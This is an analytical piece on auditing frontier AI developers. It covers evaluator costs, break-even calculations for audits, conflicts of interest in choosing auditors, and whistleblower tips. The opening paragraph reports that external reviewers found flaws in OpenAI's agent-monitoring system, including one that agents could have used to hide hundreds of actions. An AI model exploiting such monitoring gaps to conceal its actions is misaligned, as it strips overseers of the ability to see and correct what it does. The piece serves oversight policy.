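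Even restricted access can be useful. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they did not verify this. Assuming each researcher costs $300,000 a year, three weeks of work by two people cost about $35,000.

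Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years of work, which would cost $600,000 at the same rate, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for level 1.

There may be too few evaluators for many audits of this size. Analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If auditing each model took as much work as Apollo's pilot, the first 30 would take about 60 person-years and all 200 would take over 400. The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, thinks small specialist firms and the big accounting firms can meet the demand. Auditing whole companies instead of each model would take fewer teams, since one developer may have many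 models.

### The break-even point for one audit

As with tax audits, auditing a developer is worth the cost if π × P × L > C, where π is the chance of a serious false claim during the year, P is the probability of detecting it, L is the loss averted and C is the total cost.

L is much smaller than the damage from a disaster, because most false claims never lead to one and an auditor's report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If catching a false claim would prevent a $10 billion disaster one time in 100, L is $100 million. The Illinois audit provisions do not require a developer to withdraw a model after a bad report. If developers ignored half of all findings, L would fall to $50 million.

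C is $3 million if a level 2 audit has a $1 million fee and the developer's staff spend two person-years helping the auditors, at $1 million per person-year. If π is 10% and P is 30%, which is between the two rates assumed for level 2, the audit returns $3 million and breaks even. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Unknown | Range | Expected return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious false claim | 2% to 50% | $600,000 to $15 million | $3 million |
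| Detection probability | 5% to 80% | $500,000 to $8 million | $3 million |
| Loss averted | $1 million to $10 billion | $30,000 to $300 million | $3 million |
| Delay to a release | None to one week | $3 million | $3 million to $99 million |

The expected return on a yearly audit depends most on the loss averted, and negotiating the auditor's fee would change it little. The low estimate is a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing $1 billion of damage, and the high estimate is a one-in-ten chance of preventing $100 billion. Informed people could defend either, but the expected return is 10,000 times as large under the high estimate.

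Delay is the next largest unknown. The table assumes that a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue loses a tenth of a week's revenue, or about $96 million, for each week a release is late. For a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, a week's delay would cost about $1 million. Customers may spend the money with a rival instead, so the loss to the country is smaller than the loss to the developer.

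A yearly audit need not delay any release. But the auditors may then discover a false claim only after the public has used the model for months, when it is too late to prevent some of the harm. Auditors could keep the delay short by checking only the few most important claims before a release and the rest once a year.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some supporters of auditing want governments to license private auditors. Under a plan from the nonprofit Fathom, the government would set safety standards and license verification organisations, and developers certified by these organisations would get partial protection from lawsuits. An organisation could lose its licence if the developers it certified failed to meet the standards. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar scheme, while AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. Brundage and colleagues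 say that with private auditors, governments would not have to supply all the expertise themselves.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects such auditors to compete on speed and price while doing the minimum the rules require. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, but any penalties were years away and too small to threaten them.

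The deterrence condition from tax audits shows how large the penalty for a lenient report would have to be. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and would lose five years of business by writing an honest but unfavorable report. Leniency then gains the auditor $1 million. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of being exposed, honesty is more profitable only when the penalty is more than $10 million. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a $745,000 fine. Damage to an auditor's reputation can add to the penalty, as it did when clients left Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, but governments have since avoided letting large accounting firms collapse.

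A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Scholl's diagnosis. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this was changed for a random share of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

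Scholl objects that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition that is meant to improve their methods. One possible answer is to pay a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, so that auditors who cannot compete for clients can still earn more by doing better work. This is harder to arrange for AI, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied", whereas anybody with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Repeat checks would work best on the parts of an audit that have a definite answer, such as whether a log entry is genuine.

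Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the engrossed bill lets the developer choose its auditor and pick another the next year. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest. The ban on financial interests may also miss some cases. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible sale could influence an evaluator even though neither company owns a share of the other.

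### Tips from staff

Insiders often expose fraud before an outside auditor does. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases of fraud against employers in *Occupational Fraud 2024*. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

These are shares of discovered frauds, so they do not mean that an external audit has a 3% chance of catching a fraud. Some audits might have found the same frauds later, and others may have deterred fraud. The victims of these frauds were the employers, so staff may be less willing to report a false safety claim that benefits their employer and perhaps raises the value of their own shares.

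The detection formula also works for tips, with employees in place of units. If 20 employees know that a claim is false and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the detection probability is 64%. If fear of dismissal reduces each employee's chance to 1%, the detection probability falls to 18%. With π × L at $10 million, as in the break-even example, that drop adds $4.6 million to expected losses, more than the $3 million that the whole level 2 audit returns. Tips work best against deceptions that need many people. If only one employee knows and has a 5% chance of reporting it, the detection probability is only 5%.

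In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

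The researchers dispute this and say the stated reasons were a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He also wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

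The public statements do not show which account is right. A developer has a legitimate reason to punish leaks, since it will not open its files to evaluators if secrets reach its rivals. But whichever account is right, staff who cannot tell helping an evaluator from leaking may say less. A written list of what they may discuss, and with whom, would protect both the company's secrets and the flow of tips. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, according to Mondaq.

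A tip can replace an audit, but it can also make one more worthwhile. If a credible tip raises the chance of a serious false claim from 10% to 50%, the $3 million level 2 audit that only broke even returns $15 million. The auditor needs enough freedom to follow up on the tip. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
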